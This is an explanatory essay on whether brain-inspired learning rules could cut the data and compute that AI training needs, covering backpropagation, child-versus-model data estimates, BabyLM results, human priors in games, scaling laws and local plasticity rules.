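# Would Brain-Inspired, Sample-Efficient Learning Rules Change AI Capability Forecasts?

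## What is a learning rule, and what would a better one save?

An artificial neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights hold nearly everything the network has learned. A learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights after experience. Almost all current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, use backpropagation or a close variant of it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys network designs from 1943 to the present and finds that networks now compute in many more ways, but training at the largest scales has stayed close to backpropagation.

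Brains also learn by changing the strength of connections between nerve cells, called synapses. Nobody knows the exact rule brains follow, as Etter points out in *The brain as a blueprint* (2025). *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI can teach about human learning, notes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters and that their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation.

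The argument that a brain-inspired learning rule would change AI forecasts has several steps, and some of them are weaker than they look. It starts from the claim that the brain learns from less data because it has a better learning rule. If so, whoever finds that rule could train capable AI on far less data and perhaps with far less computing power. Forecasts that tie AI progress to computing power would then need revising.

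### How backpropagation works

A network that names the animal in a photograph does so through a calculation called the forward pass. The photograph goes in as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple curve called an activation function. The results go to the next layer, which does the same, and the last layer produces a score for each animal name.

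The loss is a single number that measures how far those scores are from the right answer. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training means moving every weight a small step against its slope, then repeating this many times with more photographs.

Finding the slopes is the hard part. One could nudge a single weight, rerun the network and measure how the loss changes, but that takes one forward pass per weight. ResNet-50, a popular image network, has over 23 million adjustable numbers (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022, *The neuroconnectionist research programme*). The general problem of working out which connections were responsible for a good or bad result is called credit assignment. Etter compares it to asking which moves won or lost a game of chess.

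Backpropagation gets all the slopes in one backward sweep. The algorithm dates from the 1970s, and its importance became clear with a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, according to *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. Its central step fits on one line:

δ_l = (W_{l+1}ᵀ δ_{l+1}) ⊙ φ′(a_l)

Here l numbers the layers from input to output, and a_l is the total weighted input to each unit in layer l. The error δ_l is how fast the loss would change if each of those totals changed. W_{l+1} is the table of weights on the connections from layer l to layer l+1, and the raised T (for "transpose") swaps the table's rows and columns so that signals can run through it backwards. φ′(a_l) is the slope of the activation curve at each unit's total input, and ⊙ means "multiply unit by unit".

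To find a unit's error, the computer takes the error of each unit that it feeds, multiplies it by the strength of the connection between them, adds up the results, and scales the total by how responsive the original unit was. It calculates the last layer's errors directly from the loss, then applies this rule layer by layer, back to the first. The slope for each weight is the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error.

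Suppose a unit feeds two others through weights of 0.5 and −1, and those two have errors of 0.4 and 0.1. The backward sum is 0.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the activation slope is 1, the unit's error is also 0.1. For a connection that brought in an activity of 2, the slope is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so a step size of 0.01 lowers its weight by 0.002. The computer works out each error once and reuses it for every weight leading into that unit. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* that this is why the whole gradient takes about as much computation as another forward pass.

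### Five ways to need fewer zebras

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It depends on the learning rule and at least four other things: the training objective (what the loss measures), the architecture (which units connect to which), the data, and whatever the learner starts out with. A child who hears the word "zebra" once or twice at a zoo may afterwards be able to pick out zebras in picture books, and any of these five factors could explain why.

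Backpropagation usually changes a network in small steps, so one labelled picture of a zebra barely changes the network's answer, and it has to be trained on the picture again. Taking a much larger step risks damaging what the network has learned about horses. A better learning rule might make a large change to only the right connections, so that the network could learn to recognise zebras from one labelled picture and still recognise horses.

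A different objective could have the same effect without changing the learning rule. The child has spent years watching things move and anticipating what comes next, without needing anyone to name them. By the time the child hears the word, they can already tell a striped animal from a plain one and only have to attach a label. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026), which compares children with neural networks, treats this mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples as close to how people typically acquire categories.

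A network's architecture can also reduce the amount of data it needs. In a convolutional network, whose design borrows from the visual system, groups of units detect the same feature at different places in the image. Doerig and colleagues explain that a feature learned at one location carries over to all the others. For example, a network that has learned to detect stripes in the left half of a picture does not have to learn them again on the right.

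Comparisons between people and machines also depend a good deal on what counts as one example. Unlike a photograph, a visit to the zoo shows a child the zebra walking, turning and passing behind a tree. A parent points at it, and the child chooses where to look. The visit could count as one example or as several thousand.

The last candidate is built-in priors, which are expectations the learner has before any experience. Children tend to assume that a new word names a whole object, such as an animal, rather than its stripes or what it is doing. If some of that tendency is inborn, evolution has already ruled out many wrong guesses. This candidate overlaps with architecture, since expectations can be built in through the wiring or through the starting values of the weights.

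So how quickly a child learns "zebra" is very weak evidence about the brain's learning rule. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesised that a combination of the other ingredients makes learning data-efficient: the brain optimises many different objectives, which vary by region and age, inside an architecture that already suits the problems it faces.

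To credit a gain to the learning rule, an experimenter has to change the rule and hold the other four fixed, which is easy to get wrong. Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, trained a network layer by layer, without labels or backpropagation, by having each layer compress its input onto the main patterns of variation in natural images. The network then learned categories faster in ordinary training on labels. This is encouraging for brain-inspired learning, but the first stage changed the objective as well as the rule, so either could explain the gain.

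### Why backpropagation looks wrong for a brain

Much of the interest in other rules comes from a long-standing suspicion that no brain could run backpropagation as the textbooks give it.

The best-known objection, called the weight transport problem, concerns the Wᵀ in the equation. Errors have to travel back through exactly the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward. Chemical synapses work in only one direction, so for every connection from neuron a to neuron b, the brain would need another of equal strength from b to a, as *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) notes that two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but are not always present. Even where they exist, the brain would need a way to keep the two strengths equal while both were changing.

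The timing of backpropagation is another problem. It runs a forward pass, then stops and runs a backward pass that does a different calculation. Montanari and colleagues observe that biological circuits operate continuously, with no clear division between a phase for acting and a phase for learning. In backpropagation, a layer also cannot compute its changes until every later layer has computed its error signals, a delay that *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) calls "backward locking". An early layer must store its units' activity during this delay, and then a very large number of weights change at the same time.

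The only signals available at a synapse are the activity of the two cells it joins and perhaps chemicals that the brain broadcasts widely. Backpropagation's update to a connection, however, depends on every weight and activity downstream. A local learning rule uses only signals available at the connection or layer, and most brain-inspired proposals are attempts to find a good one.

These objections are weaker than they were. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, sent errors back through random weights instead of mirrored ones and found that useful teaching signals still got through several layers. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a model of cortical circuits with separate populations of neurons for errors. The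 model learns continuously, without phases, and approximates backpropagation. A 2021 thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, argues that implementing backpropagation directly in the brain could be surprisingly simple.

If the cortex does run something close to backpropagation, its learning rule is unlikely to be what makes children quick learners. If it doesn't, that alone isn't evidence that its rule needs less data. Mirrored weights and separate phases are problems of wiring and timing, and a rule that a brain can't implement can still get as much out of each example as any other rule.

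### Can anything beat an exact gradient?

Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, but another rule could still learn more from the same examples in at least two ways.

Backpropagation computes the exact gradient only for the examples at hand. The trainer wants the average gradient over all the examples the network might receive, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of it. *Is Backpropagation Optimal?* (Zhang, Tang and Koyejo, 2026) gives an expression for the expected squared error of such an estimate that simplifies to V/n + b², where V is how much the learning signal varies from example to example, n is the number of examples, and b is any systematic bias. Backpropagation has no bias. A rule in which units predict their error from local information, instead of waiting for the actual error, can have a smaller V and so need fewer examples, but more data won't remove any bias it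 has.

Their theorems assume that what each unit can observe locally is enough to predict its average error signal. Under that assumption, backpropagation is the best unbiased method when there is no uncertainty in the error signals, but an ideal predictor does better when noisy feedback, random unit behavior or sparse connections make them uncertain.

The other opening for a better rule is that a gradient describes very small changes, with each slope calculated as if all the other weights stayed fixed. In practice all the weights change together, and in a deep network their combined effect can move the output in a different direction from the correction needed. Training on zebras, for example, can also shift the score for "horse". Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, call the match between the change in output and the error "target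 alignment". They derived it for deep networks without activation curves, which are much easier to analyse, and concluded that predictive coding, a brain-inspired rule, learns more efficiently than backpropagation in those networks. The advantage was largest in deep, narrow and already trained networks. They also cite small experiments that support this conclusion. These results are a good reason to take the idea seriously, but they come from networks far removed from a large language model.

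### Less data, more compute?

Compute efficiency is how little calculation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) A common estimate is that training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). The forward pass uses two of these, sending errors back uses two, and calculating the weight changes uses two. A model with 1 billion weights that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

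Suppose two rival learning rules each train a model with the same number of weights on a tenth of the data. The first uses a hundred times as much compute per token, perhaps because the model's units must exchange signals over many rounds and settle before any weight changes. The second also reduces compute per token, to 4 FLOP per weight, because it doesn't send errors back through the model.

| Learner | Tokens | FLOP per weight per token | Total training compute |
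|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20 billion | 6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Saves data only | 2 billion | 600 | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Saves both | 2 billion | 4 | 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

A rule's data gain, k, is the factor by which it cuts the data needed. Its compute multiplier, c, is the factor by which it changes the compute used on each piece of data. The rule therefore changes total compute by a factor of c/k. For the first rival, c/k is 100/10, so total compute rises tenfold. For the second, it is (2/3)/10, so total compute falls to a fifteenth. Repeated passes over the same text count towards c because they use more compute without new data.

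The second rival also shows how little cutting work per token can save. If a rule still runs the forward pass and updates every weight for each token, dropping the backward transport of errors removes only a third of the arithmetic. Any large saving in compute would have to come mostly from k. A rule can also save FLOP and still take longer to run, because today's AI chips suit large, regular batches of arithmetic, and Al Mubasher and Awad note that sparse, local updates typically use them less efficiently.

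A learner that saves data but not computing power could still be useful. A robot that breaks something with each failed attempt, or a system learning about a rare disease, may run out of examples long before it runs out of computing power. For a model trained on a large share of the public internet, the compute bill matters much more.

That leaves two claims to test. The first is that brain-like rules need less data than backpropagation when everything else is equal, so that k is greater than 1. The second is that they therefore need less compute, which follows only if c is smaller than k. A rule with k = 10 and c = 100 would be a major scientific discovery, but training with it would take ten times as much compute.

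## How much less data do people need than AI systems, and why?

By age 12 or 13, a child has heard about 100 million words. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart note in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) that frontier language models, the most capable ones, train on 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens. English text averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so the child hears the equivalent of about 130 million tokens, and the models train on roughly 75,000 to 800,000 times as much.

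The number of words a child hears is uncertain. A 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong traces the figure to estimates that children under four hear a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a 12-year-old would have heard tens of millions, which the organisers of the BabyLM competition round up to 100 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives about 50 million by the age of five. These differences matter little when the ratio of an AI system's data to a child's is about 100,000.

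The more important problem is that the ratio compares a frontier model with a 13-year-old, and the two don't reach the same level of performance. The model can answer questions about tax law in dozens of languages, so part of its data goes toward a breadth of knowledge that no person has. The 13-year-old has physical skills, such as frying an egg, that were learned mostly without words.

### How much comes in through the eyes?

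Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks and later ran Meta's AI research, made the best-known estimate of the visual data that a word count leaves out. His 2024 version, which the LessWrong post works through, assumes that the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Multiplying these gives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A training corpus of 10¹³ tokens, at 2 bytes each, is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data.

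The weak number is the 10 bytes (80 bits) per fibre. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured the rate in guinea pigs. They played films that mimicked natural motion to pieces of retina, recorded from the ganglion cells (whose fibres form the optic nerve), and calculated how much information about the film each cell's firing carried. Average rates ran from 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on cell type. For the roughly 100,000 ganglion cells in a guinea pig's eye, this adds up to about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about ten times as many of these cells, so its total would be near 10 million bits per second. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a similar rate for awake mice, about 7.5 bits per second per cell.

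The post redoes the calculation at 10 bits per fibre and extends it to age 12. It also assumes the second eye adds only a fifth, because both eyes see mostly the same scene.

| Step | LeCun's 2024 assumptions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 1 million, times 1.2 for the second eye |
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Total bits per second | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
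| Waking seconds to age 12 | 2 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Total bits by age 12 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

For the text, the post assumes a corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens with about 4 bits of real information each, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in total. The child's total is still about 15 times larger. LeCun also seems to have lowered his estimate. In a 2026 talk described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put all the text on the internet at 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual input at about the same. His own calculation gives that visual figure if each fibre carries one byte per second.

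The corrected total is probably still too high as a measure of what a child could learn from. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells partly repeat each other, and a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives much the same picture throughout. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human thought runs at about 10 bits per second. The estimate is based on the game of Twenty Questions, where a player thinks of something within a few seconds, and if others can identify it with twenty yes-or-no questions, the player has chosen from about a million possibilities. At 10 bits per second, a 12-year-old's thoughts total 2 × 10⁹ bits, 80,000 times less than the text corpus. The child therefore has anywhere from 15 times more data than the model to 80,000 times less, depending on where we measure it between the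 eye and thought. Nobody knows which stage learning draws on, so we can't narrow this range much.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the brain's algorithm is far better than anything in current AI, replied to the post that people who are blind from birth, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, roughly a seventh of the information in the text corpus, so the child would no longer have more data than the corpus. The post's author guesses that the other senses might double the total, which would leave a blind child with half. The two guesses about how much data hearing, touch and balance provide differ by a factor of about a hundred.

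The objection is strong against the claim that people learn quickly because of the sheer volume of their sensory data, since losing most of that data should then hurt a lot more than it does. It is weaker against the claim that some non-verbal experience matters. A blind child still handles objects, moves around, drops things and gets answers from other people, and a modest amount of that may teach most of what sight would have taught. Byrnes also points out that frontier models now train on images as well as text, so a fair comparison with sighted people would have to count those images too.

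### What can a model learn from a child's share of words?

Another way to make the comparison is to give a model no more text than a child hears, as in BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in the "Strict-Small" track. Since 2025, they may make at most ten passes over the text. The 2026 edition, the fourth, added a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese (*Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The standard tracks limit data but not FLOP (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026), so in the previous section's terms, BabyLM rewards a high k and mostly ignores c.

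The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score a little under 90%, and their pooled answers score 96%. Bazin and colleagues compared the leading entries and found that GPT-BERT, which is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks, did best. It scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

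That is close to one person's score, and the model was trained with backpropagation on about as many words as a child hears. So most of the 100,000-fold gap in data does not apply to everyday grammar.

The gap between children and models comes back on harder material. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who followed the simpler rule of moving the first "is" would say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this mistake, and they manage adult-like grammar by about five. Bazin and colleagues report that small models do barely better than chance on such questions, whether they train on 10 million words or 50 million, so more text of the same kind doesn't seem to help, at least at this scale.

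The small models also lack in-context learning, which makes large models look like quick learners. A frontier model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tried to test entrants for this ability in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* and concluded that the models had too little data for it to emerge reliably. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 20 to 40 times what a child gets. A frontier model may need much of its data to learn how to learn, which a child does with less text or has partly done before encountering any.

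BabyLM results offer little support for two popular explanations of the gap. The first is that children learn quickly because parents speak to them simply, in which case models should gain from transcripts of parents' speech. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent gain, and small models trained on such transcripts got the same BLiMP score as those trained on Wikipedia. The second is that children learn quickly because they can link words to things, in which case pictures should help models. They haven't so far, since no entry in the 2024 image-and-text track beat the organisers' own baselines, and in 2025 scores were generally higher in the text-only track. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, so the image-and-text results are better evidence about captioned photographs than about children.

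Changing the training objective or architecture did help. Charpentier and colleagues sorted the 2025 entries by method into eleven categories, from tokenisation to curriculum learning (ordering the text from easy to hard, which was popular but did little). Changing the learning rule isn't one of them. This competition is the one best placed to show that a brain-like rule learns language from less text, but it has barely tested such a rule.

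### Taking away what players already know

A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but starts with about 16 years of experience in seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. A network starting from random weights has no such experience. The LessWrong post relies heavily on this point, and its best evidence is an experiment with video games.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple platform game in which the player must collect a key and reach a door without touching spikes or monsters. They then redrew it in several ways that hid familiar cues without changing the underlying game. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

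| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
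| Objects hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects masked at once | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random. So many gave up that the experimenters had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players reported that they could finish only by memorising the level.

The experimenters also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. This needed a smaller game, because the main one was too hard for the agent. People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses and the agent took about 4 million, a ratio of about 1,300. Redrawing the small game with unfamiliar textures raised the human figure to 6,500 and hardly affected the agent. (In further tests the agent did slow down, by about half, when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Its convolutional network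 has that expectation built in.)

Prior knowledge accounts for at least a tenfold difference within the 1,300-fold gap, and possibly for nearly all of the gap. Masking every object cue in the main game slowed people down about elevenfold. If it did the same in the small game, people would need around 33,000 key presses, and the agent would still need about 120 times as many. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio of minutes from one game to key presses in another. It also understates the role of prior knowledge, because the 20-minute average excludes players who quit, and those who stayed still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the experimenters also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The experiment can't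 determine exactly how much of the gap comes from prior knowledge, because nobody can strip an adult of everything they know.

Priors can also make people perform worse. In another small game, players went straight for a princess, assumed they had won and missed hidden rewards elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What could evolution have supplied?

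Some of this knowledge is itself learned, which leaves the question of how infants learn it from so little data. Dubey and colleagues note that babies expect objects to hold together at around two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise particular objects well only at 18 to 24 months. The earlier the knowledge appears, the more it mattered in their games. This pattern could reflect an inborn head start or very fast early learning.

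The neuroscientist Anthony Zador favours innate wiring as the explanation. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* describes his idea of a "genomic bottleneck", in which evolution found good circuits over about 500 million years and the genome passes on compact instructions for growing them. A squirrel, for example, therefore doesn't have to learn to see from nothing. Copying this in AI would mean compressing a trained network into a much smaller description and then growing new networks from it.

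The human genome is too small to store a separate weight for every synapse in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or about 750 megabytes at 2 bits each, and only part of that concerns the brain. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would take about 25,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. Genes can instead store which regions connect to which, what a newborn pays attention to, and how synapses change with experience.

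That last item is a learning rule. A small genome can encode an excellent learning rule just as well as an excellent set of starting expectations, and how quickly animals learn doesn't show which of the two it encodes. This is why people on both sides of the argument cite the genome.

Innate rewards are another possible explanation. Adam Marblestone has argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that they may be an important part of the answer. Current AI systems usually have simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. He argues that the genome, by contrast, specifies many drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity and interest in other people, which steer a child towards the experiences worth learning from and mark the parts worth remembering. The LessWrong post finds the best support in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that ordinary agents never find one. An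 agent called Agent57, which gets extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a well-known Atari set. However, it played vastly more than any person would, so its results show that curiosity can help agents learn games they otherwise couldn't, but not that it lets them learn as quickly as people do. According to the post, Byrnes also doubts that rewards explain much of the gap.

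What a learner tries to predict may affect how much data it needs as much as what it finds rewarding. Korchinski and colleagues studied artificial languages in which hidden symbols expand, level by level, into visible ones. A network that predicts visible tokens needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of levels. A learner that predicts its own internal summaries needs roughly the same number however many levels there are. With eight possible expansions per symbol and five levels, their formulas imply that the second learner needs about 500 times fewer examples. Networks trained by gradient descent achieved the predicted scaling. Real language is much messier, so the factor won't carry over, but in these artificial languages, changing the objective greatly reduced the data needed without a new learning rule.

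### Would a brain-sized model need less text?

Larger models generally learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. If one synapse counts as one parameter (an adjustable number in a network), the brain has about 15 times as many parameters as one of the largest frontier models is rumoured to have, according to the LessWrong post. Equating synapses with parameters is a guess.

The calculation uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who used their results to build a model called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in that paper and found that the published formula didn't fit them. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early,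 and rounding had made things worse. Their corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

L is the loss on predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last term is the loss added by having finite data.

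Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its total loss of about 1.97 includes a penalty of 0.081 for limited size and 0.075 for limited data. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so its data penalty could be 0.157, or 2.08 times as high, with the same total loss. Because the data penalty is inversely proportional to the 0.366th power of the amount of data, the infinite model would need less data by a factor of 2.08^(1/0.366), or about 7.4, which leaves about 190 billion tokens. A model with 150 trillion parameters, the size of a brain, would need 6.7 times less data than Chinchilla.

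A child learns from 130 million tokens, still about 1,400 times fewer than the infinitely large model needs. Under this law, that model would have a loss of about 4.1 if trained on only 130 million tokens. Its uncertainty about each next token would be roughly that of a choice among 58 equally likely options, compared with 7 for Chinchilla.

The factor is about seven for Chinchilla and nearly the same for any model whose developers split compute optimally between size and data, because the two penalties are then almost equal. It is much larger for small models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal, which developers often build because they are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives a saving of about 170-fold, from 15 trillion tokens to 90 billion. This supports the LessWrong post's argument about self-driving cars. Tesla's current onboard computer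 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, so the post suggests that the billions of miles of driving data partly make up for a network that has to fit in a car.

If the scaling law held for brains, size would explain a useful part of the gap but leave a factor of a thousand or more. There are good reasons to doubt that it holds. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs covered roughly 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. A brain would be about 10,000 times larger than the largest of those models, with about one-fortieth as much text as the shortest run. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had much higher losses than the law predicts, and they left those runs out of the main fit. A person hears about one token of language per million synapses, which is far below the ratio at which the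 law had already begun to fail.

Another problem is that the formula adds the two penalties together, which assumes that a bigger model can never shrink the data penalty. The sevenfold limit follows from that assumption as much as from the data. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which size and data interact. In one comparison, the Chinchilla form's error on the most distant predictions was about six times larger than that formula's, while in another the two were nearly level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the original advice on balancing size and data holds up, but that advice concerns balanced models, and the brain is extremely unbalanced. Finally, the law describes only transformers trained by backpropagation on text. The constants of interest are those for other learning rules, objectives or architectures, which could be different.

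### An undiscovered algorithm, or several known ones?

Byrnes and the LessWrong post disagree about the cause of this gap. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. He offers the human cortex as proof that such a core can exist, describing it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. It has to be simple enough for a small genome to specify, yet people have used the same design to learn farming, science and rocketry, none of which evolution prepared it for. In his view, language models lack this core and make up for it with computing power and engineering effort. He guesses that human-level AI will need remarkably little compute to train.

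The post argues that most of the gap disappears when the comparisons are fair. Adults bring decades of experience to a new task, children learn from far more than words, brains are bigger than AI models, and evolution gave people useful drives. The post attributes the rest of the gap to a few methods that researchers already understand in outline, such as having agents practise inside a learned world model. Most of these methods save data by using more compute.

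In the comments, Byrnes agreed that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's fleet data is unfair. But he maintained that no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive like a person from 30 hours of lessons. If one could, he argued, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have been doing. The post's author replied that the resulting model might be too big for a car, and gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing agent could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Both claims are guesses about systems nobody has built, and the enlarged agent would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

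They also disagree about whether to count imagined practice. An agent that plays a hundred real games and millions in its own world model looks very sample-efficient if only the real games count. Byrnes would count them all, because people mostly take in nothing new while replaying a conversation or picturing a chess position, so imagination uses time they could have spent on real experience. Another commenter asked whether the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. If it does, much of human sample efficiency would come from computation that the comparison leaves out, but Byrnes doesn't find the idea plausible.

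On the evidence so far, it is too strong to say that known factors explain most of the data gap between people and AI systems. These factors do explain some of it, but the available estimates are limited. Visual priors account for about a tenfold difference in one game, and model size accounts for about a sevenfold difference according to a formula extrapolated well beyond its data. Nobody has shown that these effects multiply or that they apply to the same tasks. The case for an undiscovered algorithm is no better measured. It rests on an unexplained part of the gap that nobody has managed to isolate, and on the fact that brains do learn from less data.

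Neither side treats the learning rule itself as very important. The LessWrong post argues that the brain probably doesn't have a better one, because biological rules evolved to cope with slow, noisy, local hardware and computer chips have no such limits. This is a better argument about speed than about data. Byrnes expects a very different algorithm, but according to the post he means a new kind of model-based reinforcement learning, which would include the world model, the planning and the rewards as well as the way synapses change. Someone could agree with everything he says about the cortex and still expect little from replacing only backpropagation.

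## How do local and neuromodulated learning rules work?

Local learning rules differ in which signals a synapse uses to change its strength. Some rules use only the activity of the two cells the synapse joins, some add a chemical signal shared across the whole region, and some add a separate error signal for each cell.

### Learning from joint activity alone

The oldest local rule comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the cells at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the rule is Δw = η·x·y, where Δw is the change in the connection's weight, x is the sending cell's activity, y is the receiving cell's activity, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018) note in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* that under such a rule, the connection doesn't change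 if either cell is inactive.

Under the basic Hebbian rule, weights can grow without limit. Suppose a single connection has a weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.1. The output is 0.5, so the weight grows to 0.55, which makes the next output and the next weight increase larger. After 100 presentations the weight is nearly 7,000. Oja's rule, Δw = η·y·(x − y·w), adds a decay term that stops the growth at 1 in this example. When a cell has many inputs, its weights converge to the direction in which those inputs vary most.

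Real neurons communicate in spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Al Mubasher and Awad describe spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving neuron, and weakens if the order is reversed. This makes some sense as a crude test of cause and effect, because a sender that fires just before the receiver may have helped make it fire.

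All three rules pick up regularities in the input, but none uses information about the task. A connection onto a stripe-detecting cell changes the same way whether the network goes on to answer "zebra" or "horse". *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (Simeone, 2026) concludes that STDP alone can't support goal-directed learning. STDP also works over milliseconds, while the consequences of an action often take seconds to arrive.

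### Following one reward back to its synapses

A three-factor rule deals with both problems by adding a broadcast signal and a short memory:

Δw = η · M(t) · e(t)

The memory e(t), called the eligibility trace, is a chemical mark that joint activity leaves at a synapse and that fades over time. M(t) is the broadcast signal, which a neuromodulator such as dopamine could carry. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how strongly synapses learn. The cells that release them branch through large parts of the brain, so many synapses receive roughly the same M at once. In models of reward learning, M is usually the reward minus the expected reward.

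Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and grasps it on the third attempt. Suppose the attempts are a second apart, each one sets the trace to 1 at a different group of synapses, and the milk arrives a second after the successful grasp. The baby didn't expect the milk, so M is 1. The step size is 0.1. How much each group strengthens depends on how fast the trace fades. The time constant in the table is the time a trace takes to fall to 37% of its starting value.

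| Time constant of the trace | First miss | Second miss | Successful grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0.000005 |
| 1 second | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 20 seconds | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

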